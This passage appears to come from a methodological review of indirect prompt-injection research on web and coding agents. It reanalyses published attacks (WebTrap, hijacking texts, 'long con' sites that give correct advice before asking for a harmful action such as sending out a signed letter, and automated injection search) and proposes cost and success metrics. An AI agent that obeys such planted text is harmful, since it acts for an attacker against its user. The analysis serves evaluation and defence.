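Each copy the attacker plants counts as a separate text. The total length of the planted texts is part of the attacker's construction cost. The total number of injected tokens the agent reads, including repeats, depends on the agent's memory and the length of the run. These tokens cost the attacker nothing, since whoever runs the agent pays for them. Their total is still worth reporting because it shows how often the text reaches the model or a filter checking its input.

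| Attack | Text written | Text read |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle review, agent sees only the current page | 90 | 90 |
| Kettle review, agent also keeps the last three pages | 90 | 360 |
| Generic link, clicked | about 250 | about 3,260 |
| WebTrap, agent keeps every page | about 690 | about 8,000 |

The first two rows assume that the agent spends one step on the kettle page and then visits at least three others. The last row is an estimate based on the printed example, in which the texts appear at the start, after four clicks and after seven. In a run of 17 steps, about the average when WebTrap diverted the agent, the model would receive the first text 17 times, the second 13 times and the third 10 times. An agent that drops or shortens old pages would receive less injected text. Counted this way, WebTrap exceeds the clicked link on both measures, the reverse of the order in the published table.

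The study should name the tokenizer and use the same one for every attack, preferably the target model's. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly give the size of their test data in GPT-4 tokens. A character count, which Korgul and colleagues use, is a useful addition because websites set their limits in characters and character counts stay meaningful after a tokenizer goes out of use. For agents that work from screenshots, the number of screenshots showing the text can replace the count of tokens read.

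The total may also not show whether an attack fits where the attacker means to plant it, so the length of the longest single text should be reported separately. WebTrap's 686 tokens are divided among three pages. In the printed example, the third text is more than 1,500 characters long, and only the first would fit into a form with a 500-character limit.

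## Counting the turns

Besides tokens, Liu and colleagues list an average number of "injection turns" for each attack, which they define as the "equivalent number of turns" in the agent system that the injected text corresponds to. For web tasks, the figures range from 1 for a single planted text to 13.33 for a link the agent has clicked. The definition is so loose that the column ends up counting three different things.

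| Attack | Turns listed | What the number counts | Places the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or hijacking text | 1 | one planted text | 1 |
| Generic or hijacking link, not clicked | 1 | one planted text | 1 |
| Combined Attack | 2 | turns of dialogue simulated inside one text | 1 |
| WebTrap | 3 | pages that carry text | 3 |
| TopicAttack | 5 | turns of dialogue simulated inside one text | 1 |
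| Generic or hijacking link, clicked | 13.33 | steps at which the same text reappears | 1 |

### Which turns cost the attacker anything

TopicAttack's five turns are exchanges in a made-up conversation. The attacker writes them all at once and the agent reads them all at once, so the only resource they use is tokens. The token column already includes those tokens, so adding the turns separately would count the conversation twice. The same is true of Combined Attack, which imitates a user who gives one instruction and then withdraws it.

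WebTrap's three turns are three separate pages, and each adds to the attacker's work because it requires write access. WebTrap's program plants one text if the start page already holds the entrance to the restricted area, two if the entrance is one click away, and three for any longer route.

The 13.33 turns counted for a clicked link are the steps at which the agent rereads the link's text, and they require nothing more from the attacker. The figure is also doubtful. Both link attacks have exactly 13.33 turns, but whole runs averaged only 12.38 steps when the hijacking link diverted the agent on the longest routes, and 17.25 with the generic link. The 13.33 is probably a shared estimate, or it comes from other runs.

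The turn column, like the token column, includes rereading only for links. Including it for the other attacks would raise WebTrap from 3 turns to about 17 and the hijacking text from 1 to at least 10, close to the figure for a clicked link. Text and links really differ only for an agent that doesn't retain old pages. Such an agent loses a planted review when it leaves the page, but may still find the link's text in the address.

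More pages don't necessarily make an attack more effective, even though pages are the only kind of turn that requires anything of the attacker. On the longest GitLab routes, WebTrap with any one of its three texts removed did worse than the hijacking text, which needs only one page. Most of the loss from removing a text came before the agent had started on the attacker's goal. The full attack diverted the agent in 23 of 24 runs, and the two-page versions did so in 4 to 9. The three texts depend on one another, so a two-page design can require more of the attacker than a single text and achieve less.

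### Steps the agent spends

A successful attack also uses steps of the agent's run. Liu and colleagues report how long the runs were and when the agent was first diverted. Their rates correspond to 126 runs per attack, or three runs of each of the 42 cases on the longest routes.

| Attack | Runs diverted, of 126 | Average steps, diverted runs | Average steps, other runs | First diverted step, as published | First diverted step, recalculated |
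|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 72 | 15.38 | 8.63 | 5.45 | 3.1 |
| Hijacking text | 74 | 15.12 | 8.44 | 5.60 | 3.6 |
| WebTrap | 113 | 16.64 | 9.92 | 5.50 | 5.0 |
| TopicAttack | 9 | 12.78 | 9.95 | 9.60 | 5.1 |
| Combined Attack | 35 | 15.69 | 8.81 | 8.06 | 6.1 |
| Hijacking link | 8 | 12.38 | 9.47 | 9.32 | 7.1 |
| Generic link | 12 | 17.25 | 9.36 | 9.21 | 7.8 |

The published averages for the first diverted step most likely include the undiverted runs, each entered at its full length. TopicAttack's average can't cover only its diverted runs, because there were nine of them and no nine whole numbers have an average that rounds to 9.60. The same problem rules out the averages for the two link attacks. The last column removes the undiverted runs, assuming they were entered at full length.

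Liu and colleagues observe that attacks that divert the agent earlier also divert it more often. But if undiverted runs count at full length, an attack that rarely works will have a late average no matter when it takes effect. In the recalculated column, WebTrap diverts the agent most often but later than either single text. Its average of 5.0 fits its design, since in the printed example the agent first reads about the attacker's goal at the fifth step.

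Diverted WebTrap runs lasted about seven steps longer than the others because the agent detoured through the restricted area. Only 13 runs escaped diversion, so this difference is a rough estimate. Whoever runs the agent pays for the extra steps. They affect the attacker only indirectly, because each further action is another chance to fail or to reach a step limit. A long run also does not prove success. The agent submitted an answer in 99 of WebTrap's 113 diverted runs, but it achieved the attacker's goal in 72 runs and both goals in 60.

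The number of actions an attacker's goal requires is separate from the number of texts the attacker plants. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues used one fixed template to send the agent on a detour, either to a single page or several pages deep. The longer detour succeeded less often, though the attacker planted one text in both cases. The difficulty of longer goals was clearer in their test with agents that browse files rather than websites, where the agent had to find a sensitive file, read it and send it with an email tool that the user's task never required. WebTrap succeeded in 5 of 20 cases with one run per case and in 11 with three. The four rival attacks succeeded in none, even with three runs per case.

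### When the agent meets the text

The kettle seller can't choose the step at which a shopper's agent opens his review. Whether that matters depends on what happens before and after that step, and two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about it.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested agents that call tools such as calendars and file readers but do not browse the web. The main target was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Rashidi planted the injected text in the output of one of the first five tool calls, with 20 runs for each position. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth.

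Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's answer was more clicks away. WebTrap achieved the attacker's goal in 63 of 126 runs at 8 clicks and in 72 of 126 at 10. Attacks that plant one text gained more from the longer route. Combined Attack rose from 2 successes to 21, and the hijacking text from 12 to 33. The pattern is less regular on the shortest routes, which take 6 clicks. In single runs on GitLab, the hijacking text succeeded 7 times out of 24 on these routes, against 6 on the 8-click routes.

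The two studies vary different things. Rashidi moves the text further into a task that takes three tool calls, so the agent may finish before it meets the text. Liu and colleagues lengthen the task and put WebTrap's first text on the start page, where the agent always sees it. A success rate is the product of two rates:

success rate = share of runs that reach the text × success rate among those runs

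Rashidi's records allow a rough split between them.

| Tool call that carries the text | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Successful attacks | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Between the first and second calls, success falls by two thirds overall but only from 67% to 57% among runs that reached the text. The 29% at the third call comes from two successes in seven runs, too few to show that the agent had become more resistant. Success is zero at the fourth and fifth calls because every task has only three tools. The number of runs that reached the text is approximate because Rashidi counts any run in which the agent took enough steps, and agents don't always call the tools in the expected order. In one calendar task, the agent called the tool with the injected text first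 instead of third.

A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never carried out the attack at any position, partly because it was reluctant to call the tools at all. Its zeros therefore also combine cases where it never saw the injection with cases where it resisted it. According to Rashidi's abstract, attack success stayed stable when the agent could take 3, 5 or 7 turns, but an overview in the same paper lists success rates of 10%, 65% and 65%. Because of this conflict, the study doesn't establish whether a tighter turn limit protects the agent.

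Longer routes could help an attacker in several ways once the agent has read the text. Liu and colleagues propose that an agent forms a habit of continuing along its path. In their file-browsing test, an agent given a longer history of moves was more likely to continue, whether the path was right or wrong. When judging the path, it more often doubted a correct one, but it also more often recognised a wrong one, which ought to make some detours easier to detect. The user's target page also changes with the length of the route, so the comparison doesn't isolate habit as the cause.

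A test on a shopping site supports the distinction between reaching the injected text and obeying it. In *Who Pays the Price?*, BrowserUse, an open-source web agent, had to buy a product while injected text promoted a purchase the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's homepage and 97.2% of runs that began at the injected text. After inspecting the runs, the researchers attributed the gap to agents that failed before they reached the text. If they are right, about 73% of the homepage runs reached it (70.8 divided by 97.2).

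That result complicates comparisons between agents, because an agent that gets lost on the way to the kettle page looks safer than one that finds it. As agents get better at navigating websites, more of them will reach the injected text, and the measured attack success rate can rise even if they are no more likely to follow it. The test also gives no sign that a longer history made BrowserUse more likely to follow the text, since it was diverted most often when it had almost no history. The runs that failed early could still hide a small effect.

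#### An attacker that picks the moment

An attacker who could choose the step would probably choose an early one. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to attack a web agent with one injection per run. At each step, the attacker sees the current page and the agent's action, and decides whether to inject or wait. The three trained attackers chose to inject at a median of turn 2, 3 and 2, in runs that averaged about eight actions. In roughly a fifth to a third of runs, they never chose to inject.

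This preference is weak evidence about timing, because Hashmi and colleagues did not test the same attack at different steps. The pages were also simulated by a second model, and the exact words the trained attackers specified for a page appeared in under 0.5% of runs. During training, the attacker had to choose the step in advance, based on the task and the first page. It was also trained only to make the user's task fail. An early injection leaves the most time for that, and the run may end before a late one can happen.

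The same experiment shows that the number of injections is a poor measure of the damage. When Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, took over as the attacker, the untrained agent's completion rate fell from 74.9% to 23.0% with at most one injection per run. In 28.3% of these runs, the agent used up its 12 actions without giving a final answer. A tight step limit helps an attacker who only wants the task to fail, but it hinders one like the kettle seller, who needs the agent to order the powder and would prefer it to order the kettle too.

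One injection can also take the attacker many turns. Hashmi and colleagues allowed up to eleven calls to the attacking model per run. These calls use computing power during the attack, so they belong with the other computing costs.

### Helping first and exploiting later

Some attackers use the extra turns to help the agent. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, studied coding agents with web access, which write and run programs, rather than agents built to operate a browser. The attacker runs a website that guides the agent through a business task. The site gives five pieces of correct advice, each of which the agent can check on its own system. The last page then presents a harmful action, such as sending a signed letter to an outside address, as the next step of the task.

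Across 56 simulated business settings, this attack succeeded in 85.7% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. The average was 71.4%, compared with 19.6% to 32.1% for four attacks that each plant a single text. A case counted as a success if either of two attempts worked.

The averages alone can't show how much the help mattered, because the rival attacks also differed in wording. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two agents, varying the amount of help, and gave the same help to two rivals, EIA, which fits its instruction to the page, and EVA, which revises its wording according to how the agent responds.

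| Attack that follows the help | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five pieces | Codex, no help | Codex, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' own | 37.5% | 67.9% | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| EIA | 25.0% | 55.4% | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| EVA | 25.0% | 51.8% | 14.3% | 32.1% |

On ZCode, five pieces of help added about 30 percentage points to Xu and colleagues' attack and to EIA, and 27 to EVA, so the gain seems to have been about the same whatever the final request was. On Codex, the help added 61 points to Xu and colleagues' attack but only 9 to EIA and 18 to EVA, so the gain there depended heavily on the final request.

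Wording mattered at least as much as help on Codex. With all five pieces in place, the attack's success rate fell from 85.7% to 12.5% when Xu and colleagues removed the invented company policy that appeared to require the harmful action. That was lower than the 25.0% it achieved with the policy and no help. Removing any one of the four other persuasive elements instead, such as a false deadline, left the rate between 18% and 29%.

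Xu and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as trust-like but acknowledge that they can't show what happens inside the model. Other explanations are possible, because each piece of help also lengthens the agent's history, moves the task forward and gets the agent used to following the site, which resembles the habit that Liu and colleagues propose. A test could separate these explanations by replacing the five helpful pages with five harmless but useless ones, or by having a different site give the help. If success stayed high with useless pages, the attacker wouldn't need to give correct advice.

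Before building a site that offers this help, the attacker has to know how the task is done, what the agent will search for, which real but optional feature of the victim's system to exploit, which claims the agent can't check, and which authority it is likely to accept. The five pieces of advice also have to be right, which takes some expertise in the task. Because the attacker owns the site, they could add a sixth piece without anyone else's permission, whereas a WebTrap attacker who wants another page has to find another place on someone else's site that accepts text.

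The agent also has to find the attacker's site. To measure this, Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of the help pages on public domains and let ZCode search the web. It retrieved the right page in 46 of 56 cases and followed the page's advice in 43 of those. In the ten cases where it did not retrieve the right page, pages with similar titles ranked higher. This test included no attack, so the 43 cases measure how often an agent would begin to rely on such a site. The success rates above come only from a closed network with its own search engine.

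The kettle seller could do the equivalent by publishing a website that gives sound advice on choosing a kettle and ends by making his powder part of the purchase. He would have to write the guide and get it into the search results, whereas his review is already on a page the shopper's agent is likely to open.

### Three numbers to report

A study can avoid most of these problems by replacing the single count of turns with three:

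- **Injection points:** the number of places where the attacker has to plant text, and who controls them. For a site the attacker owns, the study should give the number of pages separately, because adding one requires no further access.
- **Exposures:** the number of inputs to the model in one run that contain any injected text. This needs a note on how many old pages the agent keeps, the step of the first exposure, and the share of runs with no exposure at all.
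- **Agent steps:** the length of the whole run, next to the length of a clean run of the same task, and the fewest actions in which the attacker's goal can be achieved.

Turns of dialogue written into a planted text do not need a separate count because the token count already includes them. Genuine help from the attacker does need a separate count, and a description of what the attacker had to know to provide it. Averages for the first exposure or the first diverted step should include only the runs in which that event occurred, and the other runs should be reported separately.

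Suppose a shopper's agent opens the kettle page at step 3, keeps the last three pages in its history, and finishes at step 8 after ordering both products. A clean run takes six steps. The seller's attack, a single review, then has one injection point, four exposures and eight agent steps. If the agent kept every page, there would be six exposures but still one injection point. If the seller had posted the same text under two kettles and the agent had opened only one, there would be two injection points and the same number of exposures.

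## Comparing text and turns with success rates

WebTrap plants about 690 tokens on three pages, while the simplest attacks in the same experiments plant about 185 tokens on one. The longer attack is justified only if it succeeds often enough to make up for its length. Liu and colleagues credit WebTrap with "high injection efficiency" based on its success rates, but they don't define or calculate efficiency. It can be calculated from their figures in several reasonable ways, and which attack is most efficient depends on the calculation.

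### How often each attack worked

The table below gives the number of GitLab cases, out of 24, in which the agent completed the attacker's whole goal. The first number in each cell comes from one run per case, and the number in brackets is the best-of-3 score. The user's answer is 10 clicks from the start on long routes, 8 on medium routes and 6 on short routes.

| Attack | Long routes | Medium routes | Short routes |
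|---|---|---|---|
| WebTrap | 16 (22) | 14 (20) | 12 (16) |
| Hijacking text | 14 (16) | 6 (7) | 7 (9) |
| Generic text | 8 (12) | 5 (11) | 6 (8) |
| Combined Attack | 9 (13) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Generic link | 3 (5) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| TopicAttack | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Hijacking link | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

WebTrap had the most successes at every route length, but in single runs on long routes it led the hijacking text by only two cases. Its lead was eight cases on medium routes and five on short ones.

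The next table covers the same single runs. In each cell, the first number is the number of cases where the attack diverted the agent, and the second is the number where the agent completed the user's task.

| Attack | Long routes | Medium routes | Short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | –, 23 | –, 22 | –, 24 |
| WebTrap | 23, 18 | 21, 10 | 18, 22 |
| Hijacking text | 22, 10 | 9, 16 | 12, 24 |
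| Generic text | 21, 13 | 8, 16 | 8, 24 |
| Combined Attack | 11, 15 | 2, 11 | 2, 24 |
| TopicAttack | 1, 14 | 1, 10 | 0, 24 |

On long routes, WebTrap disturbed the user's task less than any other attack. On medium routes it did more harm than either plain-text attack, and even three runs per case raised its count only from 10 to 11. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent was already less reliable at this length. That explains little, because without an attack the agent completed nearly as many medium tasks as long ones on GitLab, and it completed every medium task on Reddit. TopicAttack diverted the agent in only one medium case, yet the number of completed user tasks fell from 22 to 10, so planted text can stop the agent from completing the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal.

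The hijacking text did much worse on Reddit, where it succeeded in 3 of 18 cases on long routes, 1 on medium routes and 2 on short ones. WebTrap succeeded in 14 of 18 cases on long Reddit routes, a figure inferred from its pooled result. Liu and colleagues report 30 successes in 42 cases (71.43%) across both sites, and 16 of those successes were on GitLab. They don't label the pooled rate as a single-run result, but the user-task rate published beside it is too low to be a best-of-3 score. Most of WebTrap's advantage on long routes therefore comes from Reddit.

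### Tokens per success

The simplest way to combine cost and success is to divide the length of the text by the success rate:

tokens per success = w / p

Here w is the number of tokens written and p is the share of cases in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. For the hijacking text on long GitLab routes, w/p is 185.42 divided by 14/24, or about 318. If the attacker had to plant a new copy after every failure, and each copy had the same chance of working, the attacker would write about 318 tokens on average to get one success.

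| Attack | Long routes | Medium routes | Short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking text | 318 | 742 | 636 |
| Combined Attack | 501 | 2,253 | 4,506 |
| Generic text | 556 | 890 | 742 |
| WebTrap | 1,029 | 1,176 | 1,373 |
| Generic link, not clicked | 2,013 | no successes | no successes |
| TopicAttack | 21,740 | no successes | no successes |

These figures come from the single GitLab runs. Liu and colleagues publish only one average text length per attack, so each attack's text is assumed to be equally long at every route length.

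By tokens per success, the claim that WebTrap is highly efficient holds in comparison with TopicAttack but not with the plain texts. WebTrap succeeds more often than the hijacking text but needs about three times as many tokens per success on long routes and about twice as many on short ones.

WebTrap uses 3.7 times as many tokens as the hijacking text, so it needs 3.7 times the success rate to match it in successes per token. If the hijacking text succeeds in more than 27% of cases, WebTrap would need a success rate above 100%. The hijacking text exceeded 27% on both long and short routes, so an attack as long as WebTrap would have had fewer successes per token there even if it had never failed.

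If the texts are about as long on Reddit as on GitLab, the order reverses on Reddit, where WebTrap needs about 880 tokens per success on long routes and the plain hijacking text needs about 1,110. The hijacking text takes few tokens per success only where it works fairly often.

#### The single runs look too good

Liu and colleagues also published results for all three runs of every case, with GitLab and Reddit pooled, and these success rates are lower. On long routes, WebTrap achieved the attacker's goal in 71% of the single runs but 57% of all runs. The corresponding rates were 40% and 26% for the hijacking text, and 26% and 17% for Combined Attack.

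If the single run is one of the three, it should contain about a third of the successes. Across these three attacks, it contains 58 of 126, where a third would be 42. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large an excess. The paper calls this run "the single selected trajectory" but doesn't explain how the researchers selected it. The average over all runs is a better estimate of how one ordinary attempt would fare.

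In the pooled results, WebTrap had dual-goal success in 60 of 126 long runs and 30 of 126 medium runs. The hijacking text had it in 22 long runs and 8 medium runs, and the generic text in 17 and 10. The next table compares tokens per dual-goal success with tokens per completed attack.

| Attack | Long: GitLab, single run | Long: both sites, all runs | Long: dual-goal | Medium: GitLab, single run | Medium: both sites, all runs | Medium: dual-goal |
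|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking text | 318 | 708 | 1,062 | 742 | 1,947 | 2,920 |
| Generic text | 556 | 779 | 1,374 | 890 | 1,298 | 2,336 |
| Combined Attack | 501 | 1,127 | 2,151 | 2,253 | 11,828 | no successes |
| WebTrap | 1,029 | 1,201 | 1,441 | 1,176 | 1,373 | 2,882 |

On long routes, WebTrap uses 3.2 times as many tokens per success as the hijacking text in the GitLab column, and 1.4 times as many in the dual-goal column. Most of that drop comes from adding Reddit and the other runs, which lowers the ratio to 1.7 before the user's task is taken into account. Comparing only those two columns would therefore overstate how much WebTrap's ability to finish the user's task makes up for its length.

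On medium routes, WebTrap needs fewer tokens per completed attack than the hijacking text (1,373 against 1,947) but about the same number per dual-goal success (2,882 against 2,920). The generic text, which doesn't depend on knowing the user's task, needs fewer tokens than either.

The reason is that WebTrap often failed to bring the agent back to the user's task on medium routes. The agent also completed the user's task in 83% of WebTrap's successful attacks on long routes, but in only 48% on medium routes. For the hijacking text, the share was 67% at both lengths. WebTrap still produced the most dual-goal runs on medium routes because it had far more successful attacks.

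#### The same text against another target

Tokens per success also depend on the target model. Liu and colleagues ran WebTrap against four other models from 2025. It succeeded in 12 of 24 cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash, 18 against Kimi-K2, and 22 each against GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B-A22B. That works out to between about 750 and 1,370 tokens per success, although the attacker's method was the same each time. (It's unclear whether these are single runs or best-of-3.)

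Korgul and colleagues' persuasive texts got DeepSeek-R1 to click the planted button or link in 43% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Each text was probably around 200 tokens long, which works out to roughly 470 tokens per click for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,540 for GPT-5. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links, so planting a button instead of a link could cut the tokens per click by about two thirds with the same text.

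Tokens per success can't always be calculated for newer models. All the known techniques that *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reproduced failed, including this kind of persuasion, so there were no successes to divide by. The paper attributes part of the difference to the newer models, citing Anthropic data in which attack success dropped 38-fold between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A drop of that size would raise tokens per success 38-fold for the same text.

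### Four ways to weigh cost against success

Three other ways of combining the two numbers measure different things than the ratio does. The examples below use the single GitLab runs on long routes unless otherwise noted.

Tokens per success is a suitable measure for an attacker who must write new text for every attempt and whose main expense is text. Few attackers on the web are in that position. At the $0.28 per million tokens mentioned in the first section, WebTrap's text costs about two hundredths of a cent. Choosing the hijacking text, which uses 700 fewer tokens per success, would save roughly the same amount.

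The places to put the text can cost far more. A ratio can include them:

cost per success = (w × price per token + q × price per place) / p

where q is the number of places. Suppose each place costs $10, which is what the kettle seller might pay for a new account and a small purchase that allows him to post a review. The hijacking text then costs about $17 per success, and WebTrap, which needs three places, costs $45. On medium routes, with both sites and all runs included, the order is different: $105 for the hijacking text, $70 for the generic text and $60 for WebTrap. The price of the tokens doesn't affect any of these figures to the nearest dollar.

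The ratio also ignores how long the text stays up. If 100 agents read one review, the seller writes it once and gets 100 chances, so he needs very few tokens per success. He may then care more about which text gets the most orders before a moderator removes it, and that may not be the one with the best ratio. For example, a 10-token text that works once in 100 visits has a better ratio than a 690-token text that works in half of them.

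One attack dominates another if it uses no more tokens, succeeds at least as often, and is better on at least one of these measures. This comparison doesn't require assigning a value to a token or a success. The hijacking text dominates every rival except WebTrap. WebTrap is longer but succeeded two more times, so neither dominates the other.

Dominance can rule out a poor attack, but it doesn't help choose between the attacks that remain. It is also sensitive to trivial differences. Combined Attack uses 2.33 more tokens than the generic text and succeeded in one more case, so neither dominates the other. The result also depends on which costs the evaluator includes. Unlike the generic text and Combined Attack, the hijacking text requires knowledge of the user's task. If that knowledge counts as a cost, the hijacking text no longer dominates the other two.

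**Extra cost per extra success.** This measure asks what an attacker gets for moving from a cheap attack to an expensive one:

(w₂ − w₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

On long routes, moving from the hijacking text to WebTrap adds 501 tokens and raises the success rate by 8.3 percentage points, or about 6,010 tokens for each additional success. The same change takes about 1,500 tokens per additional success on medium routes and about 2,400 on short routes. WebTrap's average of 1,029 tokens per success doesn't show how many tokens the additional successes on long routes take, because the attacker could have achieved most of WebTrap's successes there with the shorter text.

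The measure is useful only when the two success rates clearly differ, because it divides by the difference between them. With one fewer success for WebTrap, the figure would be about 12,000 instead of 6,010, and with two fewer it would be undefined. If WebTrap had done worse than the hijacking text, the figure would be negative and couldn't be interpreted as an attacker cost.

**Best success within a limit.** The evaluator fixes what the attacker can plant and asks which attack works best. This is usually the most realistic question for someone like the kettle seller, who can post only one review. The seller can't use WebTrap, which needs text on three pages. If the review can hold 1,000 characters, the hijacking text should usually fit and has the highest success rate. A seller who doesn't know the shopper's task has to choose between Combined Attack, which had 9 successes, and the generic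 text, which had 8.

The answer depends on the character limit. At about four characters per token, the plain texts average around 740 characters, so a limit of 500 would probably exclude most of them. Raising the limit to 1,000 would admit them without any change to the attacks. Length also varies between goals. A short instruction to order descaling powder may fit within a limit that excludes a long one to create an access token with three named permissions. A study should therefore report results at several limits and count every text that doesn't fit as a failure.

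### What 24 cases can show

Each of these calculations starts from a success rate that the researchers estimated from a small number of cases. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The textbook version is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of cases. It relies on the central limit theorem and works badly when n is small or p is near 0 or 1. For TopicAttack's single success in 24 cases, it runs from −4% to 12%, although a success rate can't be negative. For an attack with no successes, it has no width at all, as if 24 failures proved that the attack could never work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals fail in small evaluations of language models, and considers the Wilson interval among the alternatives:

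(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 1 and keeps a sensible width when every attempt fails. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for yes-or-no results, where it was one of the two methods that scored best in simulations. Liu and colleagues report Wilson intervals for WebTrap's main results but not for the rival attacks. The table below gives Wilson intervals for the single GitLab runs on long routes and converts them to tokens per success, treating the text's length as exact.

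| Attack | Successes, of 24 | 95% interval for the success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTrap | 16 | 46.7–82.0% | 840–1,470 |
| Hijacking text | 14 | 38.8–75.5% | 245–480 |
| Combined Attack | 9 | 21.2–57.3% | 330–890 |
| Generic text | 8 | 18.0–53.3% | 350–1,030 |
| TopicAttack | 1 | 0.7–20.2% | 4,500–120,000 |
| Hijacking link | 0 | 0–13.8% | at least 1,850 |

The uncertainty ranges for the success rates of WebTrap and the hijacking text overlap almost completely, so these cases don't show which works more often on long GitLab routes. The ranges for tokens per success don't overlap, because the difference in length is much larger than the uncertainty about success. It's therefore fairly safe to conclude that the hijacking text needed fewer tokens per success in this setting.

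Checking whether the intervals overlap is a rough test, because both attacks faced the same 24 cases. A better test uses only the cases in which one attack succeeded and the other failed. Liu and colleagues don't publish that breakdown, but the totals limit it to a range. WebTrap could have succeeded wherever the hijacking text did and in two more cases, or it could have succeeded alone in ten cases and the hijacking text alone in eight. The first split favours WebTrap most, but if the two attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur half the time (exact test, p = 0.5). A study that used separate cases for each attack would need roughly 525 per attack for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 58% and 67%.

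The evidence for WebTrap is much stronger once Reddit is included. Across all runs on both sites, WebTrap succeeded in 72 of 126 long runs, and the hijacking text succeeded in 33. Three runs of one case are less informative than three separate cases because they share the same goal, pages and text. But even if the 126 runs are only as informative as 42 independent ones, the gap of 31 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

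These intervals describe only how the results might vary across similar cases on the same simplified sites with the same model, not how they might differ on other sites or with other models. They are also valid only if the published run was not chosen for its result, and the comparison with the other runs casts doubt on that.

Success rates of zero need the most careful interpretation. In the test on agents that browse files rather than websites, the four rival attacks succeeded in none of 20 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The generic injection in that test averages 92.40 tokens, so it needs at least about 570 tokens per success. WebTrap averages 552.25 tokens and succeeded in 5 of 20 single runs, or about 2,210 tokens per success. WebTrap clearly succeeded more often, but the generic injection may still need fewer tokens per success.

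### What each of WebTrap's texts adds

Liu and colleagues also tested WebTrap with its texts removed one at a time, which allows a rough comparison of each text's length with its effect on the success rate. The first text is on the start page, the second is along the route, and the third is at the entrance to the restricted area. Brackets in the table again show best-of-3 scores out of 24. The token counts for the shortened versions are estimates, made by dividing WebTrap's average count among the three texts in proportion to their word counts in the printed example.

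| Version | Tokens | Attacker's goal complete | Agent diverted | User's task complete | Tokens per success, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three texts | 686 | 16 (22) | 23 (23) | 18 (22) | 1,029 |
| No start-page text | about 610 | 8 (12) | 8 (14) | 3 (8) | about 1,830 |
| No mid-route text | about 490 | 9 (15) | 9 (17) | 4 (10) | about 1,300 |
| No entrance text | about 280 | 3 (6) | 4 (11) | 0 (4) | about 2,200 |

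Removing any one of the three texts shortened the attack but raised the number of tokens per success. By that measure, each text is worth including if the attacker already uses the other two. The start-page text adds the most successes per token. Including its roughly 77 tokens in each of 24 cases added eight successes, or about 230 tokens per additional success, compared with about 690 for the mid-route text and 750 for the entrance text.

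These returns can't be added together. Removing the texts one at a time reduces the number of successes by 8, 7 and 13, a total of 28, but the full attack succeeded only 16 times. The texts depend on one another, so the same success counts towards more than one of them. The start-page text alone would have gained the attacker nothing, because it never mentions the attacker's goal.

The shortened versions also don't show how well a good two-page attack would do. The researchers left the remaining texts where they were, so without the start-page text, nothing guided the agent to the mid-route page. Someone designing a two-page attack would place and word the texts differently.

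The sample is small here too. Whether 16 successes against 8 is convincing depends on how many of the 8 came in cases where the full attack failed. The difference between 8 and 9 successes is too small to show whether the start-page or the mid-route text matters more.

The results allow a rough estimate of how much WebTrap's success rate would fall if website moderators deleted some of its texts. The estimate assumes that moderators remove each planted text with the same probability before the agent arrives, and that WebTrap never succeeds with two or three texts missing. If they remove 20% of texts, all three of WebTrap's texts survive about half the time. Its success rate falls from 67% to about 45%, including the runs in which it succeeds with one text missing. The hijacking attack uses only one text, and its success rate falls from 58% to 47%. The two attacks have equal success rates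 when moderators remove about 15% of texts. Using the same probability for every text assumes that moderators are as likely to remove a 50-word set of directions as a 265-word notice telling the reader to create an access token. If they mostly remove the longer notices, WebTrap would lose its entrance text most often, and without it the attack succeeded in only 3 of 24 cases.

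## Counting failed attempts and the cost of finding a working text

Token counts, turns and success rates describe a finished text and leave out the work of finding it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker that searches for working injections on copies of websites, including a code-hosting site and a forum. When the researchers reran texts it had already found, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 26 of 30 runs. But only 18 of 55 searches against an agent built on GPT-4o, an old model, had produced a working text, so an attacker starting from nothing had about a one in three chance of finding one.

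The same comparison included a fixed template from *WASP*, which needed no search and achieved the goal in 6 of 30 runs. Syros and colleagues chose goals for which their own search had already succeeded, so the gap between 26 and 6 shows how much a successful search helps but does not account for failed searches.

### What a search consumes

An automated search repeats four operations. A language model proposes a text, the target agent runs with that text in place, a judge decides whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, and a model uses the record of the failure to revise the text. The software also has to restore the website after each run, because changes left over from one attempt could help or hinder the next. For k attempts, the cost of the search is

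set-up + k × (write + run + judge + reset)

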